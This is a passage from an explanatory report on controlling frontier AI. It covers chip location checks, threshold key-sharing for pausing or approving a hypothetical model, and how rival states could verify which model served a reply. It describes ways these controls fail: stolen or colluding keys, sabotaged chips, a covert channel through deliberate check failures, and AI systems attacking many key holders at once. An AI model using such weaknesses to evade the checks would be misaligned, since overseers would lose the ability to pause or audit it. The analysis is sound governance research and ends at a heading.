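American lawmakers are mainly interested in finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The version introduced in 2025, which TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes, would have applied this requirement within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. It would also make manufacturers report credible information that chips have been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

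One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and similar proposals to the annual defence bill. The Senate had already passed a different bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and sent it to the House. It relies on informants, who could receive 10% to 30% of the fines if their information leads to successful enforcement, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026).

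Nvidia has agreed to part of what the lawmakers want. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will also carry out physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

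Location checks of this kind would help a compliance scheme a little. If the law made every AI chip in the country report its location, Northfield would find it harder to hide a small server. But the reports wouldn't reveal which model the server was running.

Neither bill would require chips that can refuse to run, but the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse, which could include a shut-off function. If the department recommends one, Congress should decide who signs the licences before manufacturers design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in guarantees would replace the old ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Correcting a mistake in the permanent parts of the design could take just as long.

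## Does dividing a key among several holders prevent misuse?

Rollup security councils and flexHEG quorums both require several people to agree before anyone can use a powerful key, so robbing one holder or pressuring one official isn't enough to use it. This works well, but much less so if one hacker, employer or government can compromise or pressure several holders at once.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

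In a $t$-of-$n$ arrangement, any $t$ of the $n$ holders can use the key by acting together, so $t$ dishonest holders can misuse it. A group of $n-t+1$ holders can block its use by refusing to sign, because only $t-1$ others remain. Raising $t$ makes misuse harder and blocking easier.

The table compares three common sizes. It assumes that each holder, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of being corrupt or hacked and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable.

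| Rule | Holders who can misuse the key | Holders who can block it | Chance of misuse | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6-of-8 | 6 | 3 | 0.002% | 3.8% |

The best threshold depends on whether misuse of the key or failure to use it would do more harm. A 6-of-8 rule suits a key that could approve a dangerous model, but it would work poorly for an emergency stop because three missing people could keep the model running.

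The chance of misuse under the 5-of-9 rule is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{9-k}\approx 0.0009.$$

Now suppose that one organisation holds four of the nine keys, and that a thief who breaks into it gets all four. The break-in still has a 10% chance of succeeding. The thief then needs only one more key, and the chance of getting at least one from the other five holders is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. The chance of misuse is therefore about 4.1%, about 46 times higher than before. An outsider who looked only at the threshold and the nine public keys would see no difference.

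### Separate signatures and shared secrets

The simplest way to divide control is to give each holder her own complete signing key and have a program count the signatures. The alternative is to split one secret into shares.

For example, the secret 5 can be shared among three holders using the line $y=5+3x$, which has height 5 at $x=0$. Each holder receives one height, either 8 at $x=1$, 11 at $x=2$ or 14 at $x=3$. Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through her point could have any height at $x=0$. To require $t$ holders instead of two, the scheme uses a curve that takes $t$ points to fix. Real systems also work with remainders after division by a large prime.

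The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the secret. If they add $4x$ to the line, the shares become 12, 19 and 26, and the height at zero is still 5. A thief who stole the first holder's 8 before the change and the second holder's 19 after it would get −3 instead of 5. Refreshing every month defeats a thief who needs longer than a month to collect enough shares.

Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that separate signatures lack this protection. A stolen signing key stays useful until somebody replaces it, and a thief who collects $t$ keys has complete control. Porechna, who works for the company EternaX Labs, proposes requiring each holder to provide both a signature and a share of a second secret. This helps only if holders store the signing key and the share apart, since a hacker who takes over a holder's whole office would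 get both.

An AI authority should keep separate signatures because they show who signed. If six of eight organisations wrongly approved a change, a judge could call those six to explain it.

### An experiment with three signers

Fernandez (2026, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*) tested whether software can enforce such a threshold. In his design, an AI agent halts if it drifts too far from its approved behaviour, and only a signed decision from a registered person can restart it. Important decisions can require several signatures. He registered three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, and ran seven scenarios of 1,000 decisions each.

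The program accepted every decision with enough genuine signatures. It rejected every decision that had too few, that Alice had signed twice, or on which an attacker with Alice's key had forged Bob's signature.

Another test sent the same valid decision 1,000 times. The program already refused decisions more than five minutes old, but it accepted all 1,000 copies sent within that limit. Fernandez fixed this by making it record each decision's serial number. An enforcement agency would need both checks, because otherwise Northfield could end a new pause by resending the permission that ended the last one.

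These results show that the software counts signatures correctly, but not whether three real people would resist the same bribe, because Alice, Bob and Carol were keys inside one test program. Fernandez explicitly leaves stolen keys out of scope for the basic design and relies on the threshold to limit the damage. He says an attacker's effort grows in proportion to the number of signatures required, which is true only if each key has to be stolen separately.

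The list of registered keys needs protection too. When Fernandez put a wrong key beside Alice's name, the program rejected all 1,000 decisions she had signed. He didn't test the opposite attack, in which a thief replaces Bob's key with her own and then signs as Bob. The program would presumably accept her signature, because it identifies Bob only by the key beside his name. The design therefore requires a signed decision for any change to the list.

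### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

A divided key that matters to almost everyone online has been in use for more than fifteen years. The domain name system (DNS) turns a web address into the numerical address of a computer. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets a resolver (the computer that does the lookup) check signatures on the answers. The signatures form a chain that ends at the divided key, known as the root key, and anyone who misused it could sign false answers.

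ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key at two sites, in California and Virginia. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the devices that contain it never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the key, holds ceremonies at these sites, typically to sign the working keys that will protect the root for the next three months. Its *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 58 numbered ceremonies between June 2010 and July 2025.

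Technical experts from outside ICANN, known as trusted community representatives, take part. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the root zone, from this role. The representatives are not contractually obliged to do their job. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* adds that IANA publishes their names and citizenship and offers to pay their travel costs.

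Each site has seven representatives, and a signing ceremony needs at least three of them and six staff. Every representative has a key to a safe-deposit box at the site, which contains a credential for activating the signing device. Opening the box also requires a second key, which a staff member holds. Other staff know the combinations of the safes. Representatives also can't enter the room without an escort, so three of them can't misuse the root key on their own.

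Staff could do without the representatives more easily than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. The boxes are in ICANN's building, and the procedure lets staff force one open if its key is unavailable. According to slides from IANA (2020), staff had already drilled open the boxes of two representatives who resigned. The sites' design also lets staff use the root key in a disaster without the usual number of representatives, but when the pandemic began, nobody had clearly defined what counted as a disaster.

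Seven other representatives have more independent custody. Each chooses a bank box or similar place to keep a share of the secret that unlocks the backups, and any five can restore the secret. ICANN can't drill open those boxes itself, but it needs these shares only for recovery and for setting up new equipment.

*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020) quotes three options that IANA drew up in March 2020. IANA could hold the April ceremony as planned, move the date and use only representatives living in the United States, or use staff alone. In the end, according to RIPE Labs, four representatives handed their credentials to staff, who acted for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains that each credential went to a different employee and only seven people would be in the secure facility.

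The signing device still got the credentials it required, but ICANN's employees now held them all. The threshold would not have stopped ICANN from misusing the key that day. But the arrangement was reasonable, because the representatives watched by video and the alternative might have been an internet without valid root signatures.

Watching is probably the most useful thing the key holders do. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* describes a public archive of scripts, audit logs, signed files and video. Anyone can still watch the April broadcast on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* page. A staff member who drilled open a box to steal a credential would have to explain the broken lock, and to use the root key in secret, she would have to avoid alarms, logs and several colleagues.

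### What happened when people couldn't travel

The same ceremonies show that needing many people in one room can cause delays. ICANN had planned to replace the root key in 2021, but the representatives couldn't travel, according to its slides on nog.fi, a Finnish site for network engineers. It generated a replacement in 2023, abandoned it because the devices were reaching the end of their product life, and generated another in April 2024.

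The new key took over on 11 October 2026, five years later than first planned. ICANN had reported in July that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the key. On 15 October it announced that the change had gone as planned but said it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, which runs Japan's national domain. The old key is still due to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed on 22 March, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

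To keep the internet's signatures valid during the pandemic, ICANN produced nine months of signed material at its April 2020 ceremony instead of three. An AI authority could also sign a 60-day extension of N-4's manifest in advance, so that the model wouldn't come off the market just because signers were absent. But a thief could use the extension after the authority had decided to let the approval lapse. The authority should therefore keep it encrypted or in a sealed bag until staff need it, as IANA's procedure requires for extra signatures of this kind.

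### Nine keys in one company's reach

The theft from Ronin in March 2022 closely resembled the worked example above. Ronin was a network for the online game Axie Infinity, and its bridge to Ethereum released money if five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, and a community organisation called Axie DAO ran another. In November 2021, when the game had more users than the system could easily handle, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

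Hackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems, reportedly by sending an engineer a fake job offer, and used that access to obtain all five signatures and take about $620 million in cryptocurrency. The FBI later blamed a group working for North Korea. If the chance of a break-in at Sky Mavis was 10%, the chance of losing the money was also at least 10%, more than a hundred times what the 5-of-9 calculation gives for independent holders.

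The withdrawals were on a public ledger, but Sky Mavis didn't notice them for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't take out his money. It then raised the threshold from five of the nine keys to eight. That would have stopped the same attack, but withholding any two keys could now block a transfer, and Sky Mavis held enough keys to do so alone.

### Two agencies with the same boss

The two parts of each Clipper chip's key were random strings, each useless without the other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would have held one, and a division of the Treasury would have held the other.

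Dividing the key would have stopped a dishonest clerk at one of the agencies from listening to calls. It offered much less protection against a president who wanted to spy on opponents, because the president appoints the heads of both departments, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. The FBI, a likely user of the keys, is also part of the executive branch. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore conceded in a letter to a member of Congress that a future system should allow key holders from outside the government.

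A useful test is to count the keys that would be exposed by a single event, such as a burglary, a new minister or a secret court order. If that number is $t$ or more, the threshold gives no protection against that event. Clipper fails this test because pressure from a president could expose enough keys, and Ronin failed it because a break-in at Sky Mavis did. L2BEAT applies part of this test by counting several council seats controlled by one company as one.

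For N-4, the eight holders might include a court, a university, an audit office and a consumer group, with different people appointing and paying them. If the same minister could dismiss six of the eight, the 6-of-8 rule would mainly protect against outsiders stealing keys.

### Hackers who can attack every holder at once

Holders with different employers may still use the same model of computer, so a single flaw could compromise all of them, as faulty software could at a setup ceremony. A 1% chance of such a flaw in a device that all eight holders use would raise the chance of misuse under the 6-of-8 rule from 0.002% to about 1%. Requiring all eight signatures wouldn't bring it below 1%.

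AI systems with strong hacking skills make this kind of failure more likely. They may find flaws in widely used devices before manufacturers can fix them. They can also work in parallel. A small gang of human hackers would probably attack eight organisations one after another, so the first alarm would give the rest time to replace their keys. Many copies of an AI system could attack all eight in one night, so refreshing shares every month would come too late.

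The holders should therefore use different makes of device. If three holders used one make, three used another and two used a third, an attacker who found flaws in two makes could get six keys, which is enough to sign. With four makes and two holders on each, the attacker would need flaws in three. Using four makes also protects better against sabotage. Disabling one make would leave six working devices, still enough to sign, whereas with three makes it could leave only five.

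Keeping keys offline, as ICANN does, also helps. A remote hacker then has to deceive the holders, for instance by sending them a false document to sign, so each holder should independently check the source of what she signs. Offline keys are slow to use. The delay matters little for a rule change that people have discussed for weeks, but an emergency pause needs keys that somebody can use within the hour.

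### Would a shared ledger settle who owns the key?

*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a proposal on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, would prevent an AI system's output, such as a decision to refuse someone credit, from taking effect until an authority released a decryption key, a signature or a similar token. The authority would first check that the approved model had run and that the use was permitted. The proposal compares this with the encryption that protects websites and claims that it would make trust unnecessary.

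The idea could work for actions that need someone else's cooperation. For example, a bank can refuse to make a payment that lacks the authority's signature. The idea is harder to apply to N-4's replies, because Northfield's servers have the readable text as soon as the model writes it. To keep a reply from Northfield, sealed hardware would have to encrypt it first, and everyone would then have to trust the chip maker.

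The proposal also gives the key holders a strong power to block N-4, because every output would need their permission. Under Northfield's manifest, N-4 runs unless somebody stops it. An authority available 99.9% of the time would accidentally stop N-4 for almost nine hours a year, and a captured authority could stop it indefinitely by not answering.

In June 2026, a reader named Remy Wehrung replied that a central authority would attract hackers and lobbyists. He asked whether it should be public or private, and who would pay for it. He proposed a shared ledger, a record that many organisations maintain together and that none can change alone. The rules would be programs on the ledger, and European institutions, research bodies and companies would govern it jointly. Wehrung believes this resolves the question of ownership.

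Dividing a key mostly shifts the question from who holds it to who chooses the validators, the organisations whose computers approve each ledger entry. Wehrung suggests adapting software such as Hyperledger, which companies use for private ledgers, where somebody has to decide who may join. Many ledgers designed to withstand dishonest validators need more than two-thirds of them to agree. With ten validators, seven must agree, so any four can block a change. If AI developers held four seats, they could together veto any stricter rule.

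A public ledger such as Ethereum lets anyone become a validator but weights each validator's vote by how much money they have deposited, which would be a strange way to choose a safety authority.

Other powers would remain. Wehrung wants the rules to be unchangeable, but programs have bugs, and whoever can correct them has much the same power as a rollup's security council. The secret key can't be stored on the ledger, where every validator could read it, so somebody has to hold it, or several people have to hold shares of it.

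A law could specify who appoints the validators. Parliament, the courts, universities and consumer groups might each name up to three of the ten, so that no single body could approve or block a change. The ledger would then mainly add a record that is hard to alter, which a public log like those used for web certificates could provide more simply.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

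No single threshold suits every decision about N-4. A wrongful seven-day pause would cost Northfield money, but the company could recover. A lax verification key could go unnoticed for months, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. BTW Media similarly argues that one approval shouldn't cover every stage of a root key's life, from creation to destruction.

In the following rules, eight organisations share each key, though the eight may differ from key to key. The people named in the ladder of restrictions would still make the decisions. The key holders would only check that a decision had followed the proper procedure, then sign it to put it into effect. The percentages are again based on an assumed 10% chance that each holder fails, independently of the others.

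| Decision | Signatures | Chance of misuse | Chance of a block | Time limit or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 2 of 8 | 19% | Less than one in a million | Immediate; lapses after 7 days unless a judge extends it |
| Limit on use | 5 of 8 | 0.04% | 0.5% | Takes effect after the hearing; up to 6 months |
| Withdrawal, on a court's order | 6 of 8 | 0.002% | 3.8% | Immediate, after the court has ruled |
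| New rule or verification key | 6 of 8 | 0.002% | 3.8% | 30 days in a public log |
| Permission to publish the weights | 7 of 8 | Less than one in a million | 19% | 60 days in a public log |

The 19% chance of a wrongful pause assumes each holder has a 10% chance of failing, which is pessimistic for carefully chosen holders. At 1% each, the chance of a wrongful pause would be about 0.3%. A wrongful pause also ends within a week unless a judge extends it. Publication carries the opposite risk. Two absent holders could delay Northfield's release, but a mistaken approval would require seven holders to fail.

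A court's order could fail if three holders were missing or refused to sign. The judge should then be able to extend the pause until somebody replaces them. Like the manifest's signer, holders who refuse should have to give written reasons.

Two corrupt holders could also order one pause after another, giving a new excuse each time. The ladder already forbids a second pause on the same facts. The law could go further and suspend a holder's power to sign pauses if a judge found she had acted in bad faith. It shouldn't punish honest mistakes, or the holders might hesitate in a real emergency.

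For new rules and keys, the authority could copy a safeguard from DNSSEC. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new root key only after it has appeared, signed by the old key, for 30 days. If the new key disappears during that time, the count restarts. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an attacker would therefore have to keep control for over a month before resolvers trusted a false key. Verifier programs could likewise accept a replacement for vk-0031 only after 30 days in the public log. Any three holders, or a court, could stop the count by entering an objection.

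The delay protects against a false replacement key, but not against misuse of the current one. If new manifests took effect immediately, a thief with enough current keys could approve a dangerous model, so new manifests should wait in the log too. The log also needs its paid watchers, because a $620 million theft on a public ledger went unnoticed for six days.

The holders shouldn't choose their own successors, because a captured group could then fill every vacancy with its friends. The bodies that appointed the original eight should choose them, and the current holders would only sign the new list of keys to put it into effect. Changing the number of signatures required should take an act of parliament, so that the holders can't lower their own quorum as flexHEG's signers could.

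## Who should hold the keys when the parties are rival states?

Northfield can go to court if its own government misuses a key, but there is no court that two rival governments would both reliably obey. Suppose Northfield's country and a rival agree that companies in both will serve only models that have passed certain tests. Each government wants to check the other's companies, and each has to assume that the other would help its own companies cheat.

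Rival states also won't accept each other's equipment, with good reason. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. Governments that know this history are unlikely to rely on a sealed box from a rival, or even from a neutral country.

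### Why public proofs suit rivals and a shared off switch doesn't

With publicly checkable proofs, the rival government can write its own verifier program, run it on computers it trusts, and check N-4's replies without entering Northfield's buildings. If it accuses Northfield of cheating, other governments can repeat the check before deciding whom to believe. Proofs for a designated verifier wouldn't let other governments settle the dispute this way, because the accuser could have made the proof itself.

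The verification key needs more care between rival states than within one country. In 2006, the American standards agency NIST published a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG that used two fixed constants. A year later, researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the output. NIST advised against using the generator in 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness. Rival states should therefore prefer a proof system with no setup secret, and insist that anyone be able to recompute every constant in it.

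A Groth16 ceremony could also work between them, perhaps surprisingly, because each government can be its own honest contributor.

An enforcement key is much harder to share. Whoever held it could switch off AI systems that another country's hospitals, banks and army relied on, perhaps just before a war. A neutral holder would still have offices and staff in some country, and every major intelligence service would try to steal the key. Requiring several governments to sign, as with flexHEG, would help, but a state that expected to be outvoted probably wouldn't install the chips.

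Each government would therefore keep the power to restrict its own companies. Other governments could publish evidence of a breach, stop selling chips to the offender, impose sanctions or abandon their own commitments, but all of these are political decisions.

### Weak punishment makes checking harder

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, treat enforcement as one of the things that shape verification. A condition from cryptography helps to explain why. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, applies it to states that would cheat only if they could keep it secret. Such a state should hold back if

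$$d\,C>G,$$

where $d$ is the chance of getting caught, $C$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the gain from cheating.

Suppose a state gains 10 units from secretly serving a banned model and would lose 40 to sanctions if exposed. A 25% chance of getting caught is then enough to deter it. If the banned model writes one reply in a thousand, the verifier needs about 290 random samples to have that chance of catching it. If the state's allies would soften the sanctions so that it lost only 12, the chance would have to exceed 83%, which takes about 1,790 samples. If it would lose only 8, no amount of checking would deter it.

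No government can measure these quantities precisely, but negotiators who improve the proofs and leave the sanctions vague may be working on the wrong part of the inequality.

The evidence must also persuade governments that would rather do nothing. A state caught cheating could blame a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if rivals treated every bug as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the failure to error or malice.

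### Inspectors who can't punish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates inspection from punishment. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and report to the agency's director general. A board of 35 member states decides whether a country has broken its agreement with the agency and, if so, reports it to the United Nations Security Council. The board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

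This arrangement can be slow or fail altogether. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, but the Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. In June 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later, and tested a bomb in 2006.

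Still, separating inspection from enforcement probably makes inspections easier to accept, because admitting inspectors doesn't give them the power to punish. A Security Council veto also can't erase what the inspectors found. Under an AI agreement, an international body could likewise certify that a proof failed or that a country blocked an inspection, and leave the response to governments.

The agency's history also shows the limits of checking only what a country declares. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, but discovered its large secret uranium enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it, including to some undeclared places. Valid proofs from declared data centres would similarly fail to reveal undeclared ones.

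Countries can also influence who inspects them. In 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. An AI treaty could let a country object to individual inspectors but limit the number of objections, so that it can't exclude everyone with the right expertise.

### How rivals share a measuring instrument

When two states share an instrument, the inspected state fears that the instrument will reveal secrets, so it runs a check that arms-control specialists call certification. The inspecting state fears false readings, and its check is called authentication.

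The IAEA faces a mild version of this problem when it shares cameras with Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites in the EU. Its newer cameras sign each picture inside a tamper-evident housing, so both organisations can tell if someone has altered a picture. For more sensitive work, one side can supply ten identical instruments and let the other pick one at random to use and take the remaining nine apart. If the supplier rigged only one, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine taken apart. If the supplier rigged them all, the other side will find out, provided its laboratory can recognise the tampering.

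That condition is hard to meet for electronics. Cankaya mentions an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One of their systems, CIVET, uses simple, inspectable hardware to examine radiation data from a warhead and gives the inspectors only a yes or a no.

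In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that uses no electronics. Suppose a country says that an object is a warhead of a certain type and that it will dismantle it. The inspector wants to compare it with a genuine warhead, perhaps one taken at random from a deployed missile, without learning the design.

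The inspector fires neutrons through each object into gel-filled detectors, where they create bubbles that can be counted. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead will bring the total to a number both sides know. If a genuine warhead adds 1,000 bubbles at some position, the host loads about 4,000 and the inspector counts about 5,000. A fake that adds 1,400 gives about 5,400. Random variation is only about 70 bubbles, so the inspector can detect the fake. The host also randomizes the starting number so that the final count for a genuine warhead follows the same distribution whatever its design. The count therefore reveals nothing about how many bubbles a genuine warhead added.

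The host could cheat by loading only 3,600 bubbles into the detector behind the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the genuine warhead and gives 4,600. A host that cheated would go undetected through ten rounds less than once in a thousand attempts. The inspector's random choice serves the same purpose as Ben's swaps in the game with the two balls.

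The 2014 paper relied on simulations. In 2016, Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the idea with metal cubes and showed that bubble detectors could reveal whether two arrangements differed. A group at MIT used gamma rays and a foil of secret composition that masks the measurement. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian reported that this method could distinguish a uranium and plastic stand-in for a warhead from a hoax containing lead. No treaty seems to have used either method on real warheads.

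These experiments suggest that rivals can compare secret objects without trusting each other's electronics. They are less useful for counting those objects, because a country could pass every test on the warheads it presents while hiding others in a tunnel. A copy of N-4 is much easier to hide than a warhead.

### Two designs for AI

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training across many small sites and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the devices move around and states are unwilling to let rivals examine them.

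In one scheme from their report, the states would install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and build a separate, shared data centre for analysing sensitive evidence in private. Both sides would have to check the shared centre's hardware and code. The code is easier to check, since each side can build the program from the same source and compare fingerprints. They could use random selection for the hardware, but would have the same difficulty recognising a sabotaged chip.

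Cankaya tries to avoid having any chip that both sides must trust. In this design, the rival would check Northfield roughly as follows:

1. A glass fibre splitter copies all traffic between Northfield's AI servers and the outside world. A network tap that the rival trusts hashes the copy and sends only the hashes to the rival. Another splitter shows Northfield everything the tap sends, so that Northfield can recalculate the hashes and confirm that they contain nothing extra.
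2. Northfield stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it.
3. Days or months later, the rival chooses some hashes at random. Northfield supplies the matching data to an isolated room inside its own data centre.
4. The room contains at least three groups of computers from different supply chains. Northfield's government trusts one, the rival trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group reruns the model and checks the result against the record.
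5. If the groups agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The groups need powerful AI chips for step 4, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. A small, simple computer therefore gives the chips the inputs but withholds the reply that Northfield claims N-4 gave, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

The splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment are the only parts that both sides have to inspect. A technician with a microscope can see that two glass fibres touch and that no processor sits between them.

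Cankaya's design could still leak information in tiny amounts. If the rival's computers deliberately disagreed in some checks but not others, each check would carry one bit, so 128 checks could transmit a 128-bit encryption key. The two sides would need to agree on a maximum number of faults, guard the room, and watch for hidden radio signals and signals in the power lines.

Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for experts to criticise. Rerunning N-4 exactly is demanding because Northfield would have to record the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. A single operation that adds numbers in an unpredictable order could change the result, and a software update could introduce one unnoticed.

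Friendlier parties can use a simpler method called confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs an agreed analysis on private data. According to Lawfare, Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already tried it. The method works if everyone trusts the chip maker, but Cankaya assumes that rival states won't.

### Should zero-knowledge proofs now come first?

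Cankaya prefers the isolated room and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later option, if they mature. The paper bases its estimates of the computing required on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that, for a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips making proofs could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rules.

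At FlashProve's measured speed, a single H100 could make about 9,300 proofs a day, each covering 1,024 tokens, which is enough to lower the limit to 0.032%. Per token and active parameter, FlashProve needs less than one-fiftieth of the chip time that zkLLM does, though part of the gain comes from the newer chip. Chip time is therefore no longer a good reason to put proofs second.

The mismatch between integers and ordinary floating-point arithmetic is a better reason, because a rival government would have to guess whether each failed check was innocent. Song, an independent researcher, tries to solve this in the preprint *FlashProve-Next* (2026) by checking random parts of the calculation the chips actually performed, with an allowance for rounding. The method rejected none of about 1.85 million honest blocks of calculation.

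However, the largest model for which Song produced a proof with the full number of samples had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time. The default settings also tolerate cheating on just under half of the computation. Lowering that share to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much compute.

The room might also protect secrets better, because a verdict can be a few bits long, while each FlashProve proof is 19 megabytes. One H100 would send about 174 gigabytes of proofs abroad each day, almost as much as the compressed weights of Maverick. A working zero-knowledge system reveals nothing through that data, but FlashProve's prover has no formal guarantee. *Sable* (2026) presents a similar system without zero knowledge and estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal secret weights. If a bug disabled FlashProve's protection, a single chip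 might produce that many in just over two days. The model's architecture is also public by design, which a government might not accept for a military model.

Unlike the room, though, proofs don't bring a rival's computers into contact with the weights. They also let countries outside the room check the result.

The isolated room should probably remain the first choice for long conversations, training and questions about how people use a model. Proofs could already be the first choice for checking which approved model wrote a short reply, if the company is willing to serve the integer version of the model. The network taps would still be needed in both cases, since a proof doesn't show what else the chips were doing.

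Cankaya separates recording from checking, which makes this choice less urgent. If Northfield keeps its traffic and the rival keeps the hashes, the two can check the evidence in the room this year and recheck it with better proofs in 2030. A state that forged its records today would risk being caught later by tests that don't exist yet.

### Who signs the international manifest?

The two countries still need a manifest that names the rule, the approved models and the verification key. They could organise the signing in three ways.

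| | Each state signs for itself and runs its own verifier | An international body holds the signing key | A quorum of states holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | No state can stop another from checking a proof, but none can impose a new rule on another | The body's board, or a government with influence over its staff | Any group large enough to deny a quorum |
| Leakage | Public proofs should reveal little; each extra state with devices on site adds a risk | Evidence from many countries may collect in one place | Every signer may ask for secret evidence before signing |
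| Exit | A state stops publishing proofs and the others notice | The body carries on without it | Each departure makes a quorum harder to reach |
| States without frontier laboratories | Can check the proofs but have little say over the rules | Can have seats on the board | Have a say only if the founders give them keys |

The first arrangement needs the least trust. N-4 would count as approved between the two countries only if both had signed the same manifest. Neither could secretly install a lax key for the other, because each verifier program would accept only manifests with its own government's signature. But either side can block an update. If researchers found a fault in vk-0031, a government that benefited from it could refuse to sign the replacement. The treaty should therefore let either side suspend a faulty key without the other's consent, while the companies keep their logs for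 rechecking.

An international body could update rules faster and give smaller countries a voice. But the United States or China might doubt its independence from the other, and anyone who stole its key could approve models for the whole world. If it could only inspect and report, like the IAEA, a captured official could do less damage.

The effect of a quorum, one possible compromise, depends on how the key holders are allied. Suppose nine states hold keys and six must sign. If three side with the United States, three with China and three with neither, one bloc and the neutral states could impose a rule on the other bloc. The outvoted bloc could leave. The six remaining states would then all have to sign every change, and one further departure would make signing impossible. The two powers would probably insist on vetoes from the start, and the quorum could then approve only what both of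 them already wanted.

States without frontier laboratories have a legitimate claim to take part, because a dangerous model can harm their citizens too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. Under an AI agreement, inspections could instead fall mainly on the countries that have the laboratories. Any country has the resources to check a FlashProve proof. A country that both sides trusted could also supply the third group of computers in the isolated room.

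The best starting point is probably for each power to sign for itself and run its own verifier, while an international body inspects sites and keeps a public log. Other states could join the body's board at once and help write the rules, even if a rule took effect between the two powers only when both had signed it.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

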